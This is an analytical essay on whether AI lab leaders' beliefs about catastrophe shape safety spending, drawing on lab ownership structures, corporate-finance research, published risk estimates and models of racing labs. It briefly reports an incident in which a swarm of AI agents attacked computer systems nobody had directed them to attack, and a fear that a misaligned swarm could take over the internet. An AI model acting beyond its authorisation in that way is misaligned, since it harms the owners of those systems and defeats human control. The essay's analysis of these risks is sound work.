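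The designers had considered supporting factors, so the programme included food. But Bangladeshi families often gave the child the project's food instead of the usual meal, and gave that meal to someone else. Men did the shopping, and in many households a mother-in-law ran the kitchen. Cartwright suggests that the same general principle may well have held in both places, that extra food helps a child when whoever controls the food knows how to use it. The programme made use of that principle in Tamil Nadu but not in Bangladesh.

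AI labs and ordinary firms might share a principle, for example that leaders spend money to avoid losses they expect. But a lab leader could follow that principle by racing a careless rival instead of funding safety. A leader who prefers to fund safety still needs, among other things, research projects that seem likely to help and authority over the budget.

If one took this argument as a reason to ignore outside evidence altogether, it would prove too much. A regulator who has to decide which labs to inspect first will end up with some ranking. Treating two labs alike whatever their leaders believe amounts to forecasting that beliefs make no difference, and that forecast needs evidence too. Pritchett and Sandefur treat an estimate for a new place as a weighted mix of outside and local evidence, so that ignoring the outside evidence means giving it a weight of zero. (Someone with no decision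 to make can, of course, simply decline to forecast.)

"Context Matters for Size" found that, in research on class size and private schooling, weaker studies from the right place were a better guide than randomised trials from elsewhere. The same reasoning favours a lab's own record over studies of public companies.

People who run randomised trials have a more practical answer to Cartwright. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Generalizability Puzzle* describes how J-PAL, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised Rwanda on a programme that had worked in Kenya. Kenyan pupils had watched a short video and seen figures showing that older men were more likely to have HIV. Over the next year, the number of teenage girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60%.

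J-PAL asked why the programme had worked in Kenya, rather than whether Rwanda was like Kenya in general. It had probably worked because the Kenyan girls had not known which men were riskier. A two-week survey found that most Rwandan girls already knew. They also greatly overestimated how common HIV was. 42% of the pupils thought that more than a fifth of men in their twenties had it, when the true rate among men aged 25 to 29 was 1.7%. Accurate figures might therefore have made unprotected sex seem safer and increased it. J-PAL advised Rwanda to look at other approaches.

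The same reasoning can also justify applying findings from one place to another that looks very different. When J-PAL's colleagues in Chicago designed a tutoring programme for high-school boys who had fallen years behind, they drew partly on trials in Kenya and India. In all three places, lessons were well above the pupils' level, and teaching them at the right level helped.

This approach depends on knowing why the original result occurred, and Stanford Social Innovation Review concedes that there was little evidence on this even for the Kenyan programme. There is even less for executives' beliefs, since researchers disagree about whether the beliefs themselves affect investment. But some of the local facts are easy to check. For an AI lab, the first ones to establish are whether the leader can set the safety budget and whether the leader thinks a bigger one would reduce the danger.

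## How do ownership and control differ at AI labs?

A leader can set the safety budget only within the limits allowed by the people who own and govern the lab. By December 2026, several AI labs were publicly traded or belonged to companies that were, despite their reputation as private start-ups backed by a few venture capitalists. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. SpaceX, the rocket company that contains SpaceXAI, listed in June. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to companies that went public years ago, and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

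DeepSeek, which grew out of Liang's hedge fund, and OpenAI are the main exceptions. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). It had also cut its current fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

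A company can sell shares to the public without giving up control, so being publicly listed doesn't settle how free its leader is. Dual-class stock gives some shares more votes than others, usually so that founders keep a majority of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Such companies were therefore probably a small minority in the older studies of executives' beliefs.

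| Lab | Listing | Who has most say over the board |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nasdaq, November 2026 | An independent trust, then the seven co-founders |
| OpenAI | Private | A nonprofit foundation |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed | Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | Listed | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, listed June 2026 | Musk |

### Who decides at Anthropic

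Anthropic had to describe its governance in detail before it could sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of its prospectus, lists five classes of stock:

- Class A is the ordinary stock that the public can buy, with one vote per share.
- Class N has the same financial rights but no votes, except where the law requires them. Most of its holders are business partners.
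- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company formed by the seven co-founders. It has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits.
- Class T is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders, who can use it to vote on a few specified matters.

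By Lichtenberg's account, the co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Class F gives them 50.1% of the general vote. Each has promised to give away 80% of their shares, which would not reduce that percentage.

Suppose Amodei wanted to double the proportion of its resources that Anthropic devotes to safety, and the public shareholders objected. They would lose any general vote, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes. But Amodei would still need the support of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats, and the trust elects the other four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). If the trustees thought Amodei was neglecting safety, they could also replace their directors with people willing to appoint a new chief executive.

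Anthropic is a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for a listed company in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. The founders' majority applies only to the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill, so their position is less secure than the term suggests.

The trust's power is also limited. Zinner notes that one of its four board seats needs a further approval, so it may be able to fill only three by itself. The founders can also overrule it if employees side with them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October version of the prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang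 wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions, which suggests broader direct powers than it has.

The trustees choose their own successors. In October, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and the fact that none of the four made a career in AI safety research supports his view. Such trustees might well dismiss a reckless chief executive, but they seem less likely to argue over how many researchers should study deceptive models.

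Amodei also can't cast the founders' votes by himself. Unless a majority of the founders agree on how to cast them, the Class F votes follow the split among the Class A votes. The founders lose their share of the votes if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days. A researcher who wants to predict Anthropic's choices should therefore ask what at least four of its seven founders believe, since Amodei's own estimate of the danger is only a guide to their views.

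Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its directors are legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors a legal defense for safety spending that shareholders would prefer to avoid. But it sets no minimum, and a board that sincerely believed in faster development could use the same duty to defend a small safety budget. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, not the people a dangerous model might harm.

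These arrangements are new. Under the trust's original design, its trustees chose one of five directors, with a majority to come later, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust gained its present right to elect four of seven directors only in February 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the founders' share as the first extra voting power that Anthropic's leaders have had. Anthropic therefore made its past spending decisions under different controls, so they are a less reliable guide to what its founders will do now.

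### A foundation, and three sets of founders

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation overseen by a body with a mission, but that body, the OpenAI Foundation, is a nonprofit that owns part of the business. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. At that point, it held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and Altman received none.

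The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, attached conditions to the restructuring. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's directors have to balance the company's purpose against returns, so OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper. But a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) expects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure made it harder to go public at a good price.

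OpenAI has shown how far formal control can differ from actual control. On 17 November 2023, its nonprofit board exercised its right to dismiss Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The investors had no votes on the board, but OpenAI needed their money, and Microsoft had offered to hire any staff who quit.

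People still dispute why the board acted, and its public complaint was about Altman's candour, so the episode can't be read simply as a victory for commercial interests over safety. It does show that staff can overturn a decision by the people formally in charge. At a lab where most researchers care about safety, the same power could stop a leader who isn't worried about it from cutting the safety budget. OpenAI's staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since they were about to sell some of their shares at a high price.

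Zuckerberg has about 60% of Meta's votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, and no trust or foundation chooses Meta's directors. If he decided that superintelligence was likely to kill people, other shareholders could complain, sell or sue, but they couldn't vote him out. The same article reports that SpaceX's dual-class stock gives Musk significant voting power.

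Hassabis founded DeepMind but doesn't control it. He answers to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Page and Brin together have slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes. Hassabis's beliefs may still shape how DeepMind divides its own budget, but the size of that budget and when Google puts a model into its products depend on people who have said less than he has about AI catastrophe.

### Investors without votes, and suppliers

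Anthropic's largest business partners hold Class N stock, which carries no general vote. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in this class. Seven companies also bought $26 billion of Class N shares privately alongside the public offering: Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, TSMC Partners, Nvidia, AMD and Micron. Zinner reports that five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

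Suppliers get their influence from contracts. Broadcom supplies equipment to Anthropic, offers it loans to help pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic receives and starts using AMD's chips. Other terms govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

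They can matter without anyone using them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes an amended filing in which Anthropic's compute commitments came to $895.4 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that pace. According to Zinner, Anthropic has contracted to pay about $70.7 billion by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same pace.

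If Anthropic held back a finished model for two months of extra testing, about $12 billion in commitments would fall due in that time whether or not the new model earned anything. Older models would still bring in money, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could afford one such delay and probably several. A long industry-wide slowdown would be harder to afford, because the commitments assume that demand keeps growing. The share sale removed some of this pressure, because Google's and AMD's purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash that Anthropic already has.

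Contracts of this kind mainly affect whether a lab can delay a release. A supplier wants Anthropic to take the processors and pay for them, and has little reason to care whether they run safety experiments or train the next product. Amodei could give safety a larger share of compute without breaking any agreement of the kind Zinner describes. A leader's beliefs may therefore affect how a lab divides its staff and processors even when they have no visible effect on release dates, and a study that measured only one of these effects could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

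Google has a more unusual position than Anthropic's other suppliers. It sells Anthropic computing capacity, owns more than an eighth of the company, and competes with it through Google DeepMind.

### Evidence from firms that resemble labs more closely

Several studies cover the kinds of company that the main research on executives' beliefs largely missed.

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) uses records of chief executives' hospital stays in Denmark, where most companies are private. A hospital stay temporarily takes the leader's attention away but leaves the same leader, board and plans in place, which avoids the problem that boards choose leaders to suit their plans. Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital, while stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. The effects were larger in family-controlled firms, growing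 firms and industries that depend on skilled people.

The study of hospital stays among leaders of Danish firms is the best outside evidence that AI lab leaders matter more than most, because AI labs are growing fast and depend on skilled people, and founders control several of them. But a hospital stay interrupts a leader's work without changing the leader's beliefs. If investment fell because nobody else could sign the contracts, that would show that the leader was needed, but not how the leader's outlook shaped the spending. An AI lab with thousands of employees, or seven co-founders, may also cope with an absence better than a small Danish manufacturer.

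In *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions* (2013), Graham, Harvey and Puri gave psychological tests to senior executives, many of them at private firms. More risk-tolerant chief executives ran companies that made more acquisitions, and optimism was related to how companies financed themselves. These results extend the link between leaders' attitudes and company behaviour beyond listed firms. They don't remove the selection problem, though, and general optimism about life differs from a forecast about AI.

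Research on stock market listing might suggest that Anthropic's leaders lost some freedom in November. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news. That pattern is consistent with executives holding back spending to protect the next quarter's profit. Such executives would have an obvious reason to hold back spending on safety research, which rarely raises profit within a quarter.

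The opposite can happen when projects need a lot of capital. In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, Gilje and Taillard (2016) studied more than 74,000 natural gas projects and found that private firms responded less to new opportunities than listed firms did. Private firms tended to sell projects that needed heavy spending to listed companies. In their need for capital, AI labs are closer to gas drillers than to the average company, so going public may have allowed Anthropic's leaders to afford more.

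Companies that go public may differ in many ways from those that don't, so Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared only firms that had filed to go public. Some withdrew because the Nasdaq index fell in the following weeks, which had nothing to do with the quality of their research. The firms that went public later produced patents with about 40% fewer citations each than those of the firms that withdrew. Skilled inventors left the newly public firms and those who stayed became less productive, although the firms also hired new inventors and bought innovations from outside.

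If Bernstein's finding applies to AI labs, a lab's more original research would suffer after it goes public, perhaps including safety research, whatever its leader thinks. The effect was weaker at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board and was presumably harder to dismiss. Anthropic's chair is its president, Daniela Amodei, who co-founded the company with her brother Dario, the chief executive, and others. Bernstein used patents to measure innovation, but they are a poor measure of safety work, which labs often publish or keep internal. The size of the effect therefore shouldn't carry over to safety research, even if its direction does.

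Foundation-owned companies are the large group whose ownership is most like OpenAI's. Foundations control several of Denmark's best-known companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned Danish companies changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. A mission-minded owner seems to make a company's conduct steadier.

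The Danish foundations, however, want their companies to last, while an AI lab's mission might one day require it to stop selling its best product. The Danish evidence doesn't cover that situation. Anthropic's trust is further from the Danish model than OpenAI's foundation is, because the trust has no financial stake in the company. Its trustees would lose no money by slowing Anthropic down, but they also lack the income and staff of a large owner.

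### Does control make beliefs matter more?

A simple model shows how the two sides of this evidence fit together. Let *d* stand for managerial discretion, from 0 for a leader with no freedom to 1 for a leader with complete freedom. Suppose that a lab's safety share is a weighted average:

Safety share = *d* × (the share the leader wants) + (1 − *d*) × (the share everyone else wants)

"Everyone else" includes directors, investors, suppliers, staff and regulators. The figures below are invented. A worried leader wants a safety share of 20% and an unworried one wants 8%.

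| Lab | *d* | Everyone else wants | Share under a worried leader | Share under an unworried leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder in full control | 0.9 | 10% | 19.0% | 8.2% |
| Strong commercial investors | 0.3 | 10% | 13.0% | 9.4% |
| Strong mission rules | 0.3 | 18% | 18.6% | 15.0% |

Changing the leader's belief moves the safety share by 10.8 points in the founder-controlled lab and by 3.6 points in each of the others. Founder control strengthens the link between belief and spending, but it doesn't by itself raise spending. Under an unworried leader, the lab with strong mission rules gives far more to safety than the founder-controlled lab does. Someone who saw only its high safety share might attribute it to the leader's fears, even though most of that share would remain under any leader.

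At some labs, the two terms that the model separates are connected. Anthropic's founders set up its trust and hired the early staff, and people worried about AI may be more willing to work for a leader who shares their worry. The founders' beliefs from years ago may therefore have shaped what "everyone else" wants today. If so, those beliefs would have had a large effect on safety spending, but a later change of mind by Amodei would have a much smaller one.

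An executive's discretion also depends on the decision. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes and could probably double its safety staff on his own authority. But if Meta went a year without new models, researchers would leave for rivals who want to hire them, its share price would fall, and it might be sued.

Few leaders of the main American labs have both firm control of their company and strong concern about AI risk. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but each could be removed by a board, a foundation or a parent company. Zuckerberg has the firmest control and has shown the least concern. Only Musk has extra voting power and also says the odds of doom are high. If founder control makes a leader's beliefs matter more, the effect of concern on safety spending should be clearest at his company, SpaceXAI.

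## Are beliefs about AI catastrophe like ordinary business beliefs?

Musk's control of SpaceXAI lets him act on his fears, but outsiders can't infer from that control how he will act on them. A belief that AI may kill everyone differs from a sales forecast in how soon events correct it, who bears the loss, whether the leader's own investments reveal it, and how much one company can change the outcome.

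### Feedback, losses and influence

Years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about whose estimate of extinction risk is right. Suppose one leader puts the risk at 2% a year and another at 0.2%, and five years pass safely. Someone who had thought the two leaders equally likely to be right would now give the more worried leader a 48% chance of being right, down from 50%. In contrast, five years of sales figures would easily settle a tenfold disagreement about sales.

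Smaller incidents provide some evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Amodei says he changed his mind in 2026 partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused catastrophic damage, but admits that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Two leaders could draw opposite lessons from it, and their companies' later financial results would not show which of them was right.

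When sales disappoint, a company's owners and staff bear most of the loss, but an AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who had never used the product. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs and assumes that a catastrophe started by any one of them destroys the value of all three. Each lab therefore takes account of only a third of the danger it adds, and the model leaves out losses to the rest of the world. Companies usually pay premiums to insure against some of their risks, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

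A company that improves its product can usually expect to sell more. A lab's leader also has a personal reason to be careful, since they would die in an extinction too, but slowing their own lab removes only part of the danger because a rival could still cause it. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all the labs together, its rivals slow down too, but not all the way to that pace.

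### Why shareholdings reveal nothing about extinction

Malmendier and Tate could infer chief executives' confidence in their companies from how long they held their stock options, because a pessimistic executive could cash out and invest the money somewhere safer. The same method wouldn't reveal whether an executive expects AI to kill everyone, because no other investment would be safer in that case.

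Suppose $100 of a lab's shares will be worth $110 in a year, and $100 of government bonds will be worth $104, if humanity survives. If it doesn't, both will be worth nothing. A leader who sees no risk of extinction expects $110 from the shares and $104 from the bonds. A leader who puts the risk at 25% expects $82.50 and $78. Both leaders should keep the shares, because the risk reduces the two figures by the same proportion.

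The options measure could even mislead. A chief executive who expects AI to become enormously powerful has reason both to fear it and to expect large profits if it goes well. This person would keep the shares, and a researcher using the measure would classify them as overconfident.

Share prices also don't reveal whether investors expect a catastrophe. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above their offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The price could have risen that much whether investors think extinction is impossible or think it is likely but can't trade on that belief.

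Leaders' shareholdings can still be evidence of what they believe about smaller disasters. If an AI system damaged the internet and a court held its developer liable, the developer's shares would fall while bonds kept most of their value, so a leader who expected this would have reason to sell their shares.

A loan can, in principle, reveal how likely someone thinks human extinction is. A sceptic lends a worried person money today, and the borrower repays an unusually large sum in ten years if humanity is still here. The more likely the borrower thinks extinction is, the more they should be willing to promise to repay. But a billionaire founder has little use for the money, so refusing such a loan wouldn't show much about the founder's beliefs.

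### What the published probabilities measure

Without revealed beliefs, researchers have to rely on what leaders say. The usual shorthand is "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people use it to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control (Axios, September 2026).

Amodei gave his 25% on a conference stage in September 2025, after an interviewer asked for his p(doom). According to Axios, he said he hated the term and put the other 75% on things going "really, really well". Those figures leave out mediocre outcomes, so he was probably expressing roughly how his fears and hopes compare. Nolan describes Amodei's range of 10% to 25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity, which is a much narrower event than things going badly.

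Estimates of catastrophe are hard to compare unless they cover the same period as well as the same event. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei's 25% estimate has no end date. If it covered a century, it would amount to about 0.3% a year, which is lower than Hubinger's rate of at least 1% a year even though Amodei's total is higher.

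Other statements are conditional. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Calculating a p(doom) from this would also require the probability that somebody builds it that way.

People also interpret these probabilities differently. Axios notes that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while most other people hear it as they would a 10% chance of a plane crash.

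The table gives the latest sourced statement from the head of each main lab and from Pichai, whom Hassabis reports to. The entries for Hassabis and Musk come from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which says that Hassabis, Musk and Altman soon supported Amodei's call to slow the development of AI capabilities.

| Leader | Latest statement | Date | Own number |
|---|---|---|---|
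| Amodei, Anthropic | AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models | September 2026 | 10–25% |
| Altman, OpenAI | "we are just sailing in unknown waters" | September 2026 | None |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Supports slowing down | September 2026 | None |
| Pichai, Google | The underlying risk is "actually pretty high", but he is optimistic | 2025 | None |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | Supports slowing down | September 2026 | Up to 20% |
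| Zuckerberg, Meta | Deception by AI is a longer-term, theoretical risk | 2024 | None |
| Zhang, Z.ai | Signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe | October 2025 | None |
| Liang, DeepSeek | Rarely speaks in public | | None |

Only two of the eight executives have given a number. Zuckerberg's statement is about two years older than most of the others, and AI changed a great deal in that time. A researcher who compared it with Amodei's latest essay could mistake the effect of those changes for a difference between the two men.

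The leaders' recent positions are also harder to tell apart, since four of them now support slowing down. Gan notes that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed, so a company could sign it even if its leaders had little fear of catastrophe.

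Even when an executive gives a clear probability of catastrophe, it doesn't show what they will do about it. After releasing a new model in July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely be good, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the alternative, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Someone else who also put the chance of catastrophe at 20% might have stopped building AI.

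### Anthropic's essays and its prospectus

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) covers Amodei's longest public warning about AI, published in January 2026. In September, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned AI swarm could take over the entire internet, and he called building AI too fast "reckless".

In the prospectus it published in October, Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The passages that drew most attention give no probability or date for these risks. Anthropic also warns that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

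Readers disagreed about the tone. Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz objected that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both readings are fair, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but milder than what Anthropic's chief executive had published a month earlier.

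The prospectus is also more explicit about commercial needs than Amodei's essay. In a September draft, Anthropic admitted that the returns on safety spending were unclear and stressed the need to keep releasing models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Mowshowitz takes the October version to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the industry does. Amodei takes a similar position in his essay, so the two documents differ more in emphasis than in policy.

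The State of AI, a news site, argues that the prospectus is more informative because a company states its risk factors under legal liability. That helps to show that Anthropic regards the risk as real, but it is little help in judging how large Anthropic thinks the risk is. A company is in more legal danger for leaving out a risk than for including a remote one, so lawyers include almost everything.

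### Is the talk of catastrophe marketing?

When Hubinger's estimate spread online, weeks before Anthropic went public, some people dismissed it as fear marketing. The criticism has some merit, because warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful, and The State of AI argues that such warnings helped set Anthropic apart as the safety-conscious lab. Anthropic's reputation for safety also helped with hiring. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, joined partly because of it.

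Coxon then resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. In August 2026 Amodei denied that he was responsible for the public's sense of doom about AI but conceded a problem of trust (Ma, 2026). A company that only wanted to sell software would probably have chosen a less alarming message.

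Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has been more expensive, but it is weaker evidence of what the company believes about extinction. The company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that the prospectus warns of lost or delayed sales as a result. Someone could accept such losses on principle while thinking extinction very unlikely.

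The timing also counts against the simplest version of the charge. Amodei signed the statement on extinction risk in 2023 and gave his 25% estimate before September 2025, long before Anthropic sold shares to the public. But a sincere fear can also be good marketing, and a company has little reason to correct a fear that brings in recruits. The downsides of the warnings for the company make it unlikely that they are pure invention, but don't help anyone tell whether an executive sincerely puts the risk at 5% or 25%.

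### Why equally worried leaders might do opposite things

Researchers might not be able to predict safety spending even if they solved all these problems and knew exactly how likely each leader thought a catastrophe was. A small model with invented numbers shows why.

A lab gives a share *s* of its resources to safety and competes with one rival to build the most advanced AI. Safety work costs it ground, so its chance of leading is

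*w* = 0.5 − 0.4*s*

With no safety work it has an even chance, and with nothing but safety work it has a 10% chance. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if the lab leads without having done any safety work. Safety work can cut this by up to half. If the rival leads, the probability is *r* times *p*, so *r* measures how dangerous the rival is by comparison. Overall,

Probability of catastrophe = *p* × [*w*(1 − 0.5*s*) + (1 − *w*)*r*]

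| Share given to safety | Equally dangerous rival (*r* = 1) | Rival twice as dangerous (*r* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00*p* | 1.50*p* |
| 0.25 | 0.95*p* | 1.55*p* |
| 0.625 | 0.92*p* | 1.67*p* |
| 1 | 0.95*p* | 1.85*p* |

If the rival is equally dangerous, the safest share for the lab to devote to safety is 0.625. Above that, the lab is more careful but leads too rarely for its care to protect many people. If the rival is twice as dangerous, the safest share is zero, because whenever the lab loses the lead, a more dangerous developer takes it. Between these cases, the safest share is 1.625 − *r*, where *r* is how many times as dangerous the rival is, until it reaches zero at *r* = 1.625.

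The probability *p* doesn't appear in that formula because it multiplies the whole expression. Raising it from 10% to 25% makes every option worse by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Two leaders who agree on 25% may therefore choose opposite policies. One may pay for safety research because they think a competitor would be about as careful, while the other puts everything into staying ahead because they think the competitor is reckless.

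The probability matters again if the leader also wants to win. Suppose the leader values certain victory as much as a 5-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe. Against an equally dangerous rival, the leader's preferred share becomes 0.625 − 0.05/*p*. That is 0.125 for a leader who puts *p* at 10% and 0.425 for one who puts it at 25%, so the more worried leader spends more on safety. Against a rival twice as dangerous, both still spend nothing. A published p(doom) can help predict spending among leaders who agree on how dangerous their rivals are, but none of the leaders in the table has published an estimate of that danger.

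The model assumes that the rival never reacts, although a real one might copy the lab's caution or exploit it. It assumes that safety work never helps sell the product, and that the lab can't persuade the rival to slow down, press for regulation, or publish findings that make the rival safer. If both labs gave 0.625 and neither lost ground, the probability would fall to about 0.69*p*, compared with 0.92*p* when one lab does so alone. The model also takes *r* as given, but leaders have an obvious motive to believe that their competitors are worse.

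### Published models of racing labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of such a race, also makes the choice of safety depend on competition. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds another team's success, from 0 (indifference) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

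Suppose that capabilities vary between 0 and 1 and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. With full enmity, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers these probabilities to zero and 60%. If two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. All the teams agree about how dangerous a given level of safety is, so differences in fear don't explain these results.

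*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms race, they put more resources into speed and fewer into safety. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each would expect achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's school of public policy, that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

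This would explain how a leader can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also makes political statements harder to use as evidence of belief, because a firm may support common rules to escape pressure from its rivals. In this model, unlike the small one, competitors should slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution, so one lab's restraint can achieve more.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion for a race between two countries. A catastrophe would be equally bad for the country that deploys AGI first and the one that waits, so the loss cancels out when a country compares leading with following. But a country that thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, equal to the loss multiplied by the difference in probability. This reason grows with the feared loss, so the most frightened competitor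 may race fastest. Tan points out that Amodei, Musk and Altman have each justified their work by claiming to be more careful than their competitors, which can't be true of all three. The result depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead if the country waits, which rules out mutual restraint.

Worry about a rival can change behaviour even in a laboratory experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices reflected early momentum, the opponent's actions and the fear of falling behind, as well as their attitudes to risk. The participants weren't running companies, so the experiment is better evidence that this effect exists than of how large it would be in companies.

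Safety spending may also be a poor measure of how much a leader fears catastrophe. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three labs racing at full speed face a 75% probability of catastrophe. Forcing each lab to give 25% of its compute to safety lowers this to 53.6%, while agreeing on the best common pace lowers it to 4.1%. A leader who believed something like this might put most of their effort into getting rivals to slow down and leave the safety budget roughly unchanged.

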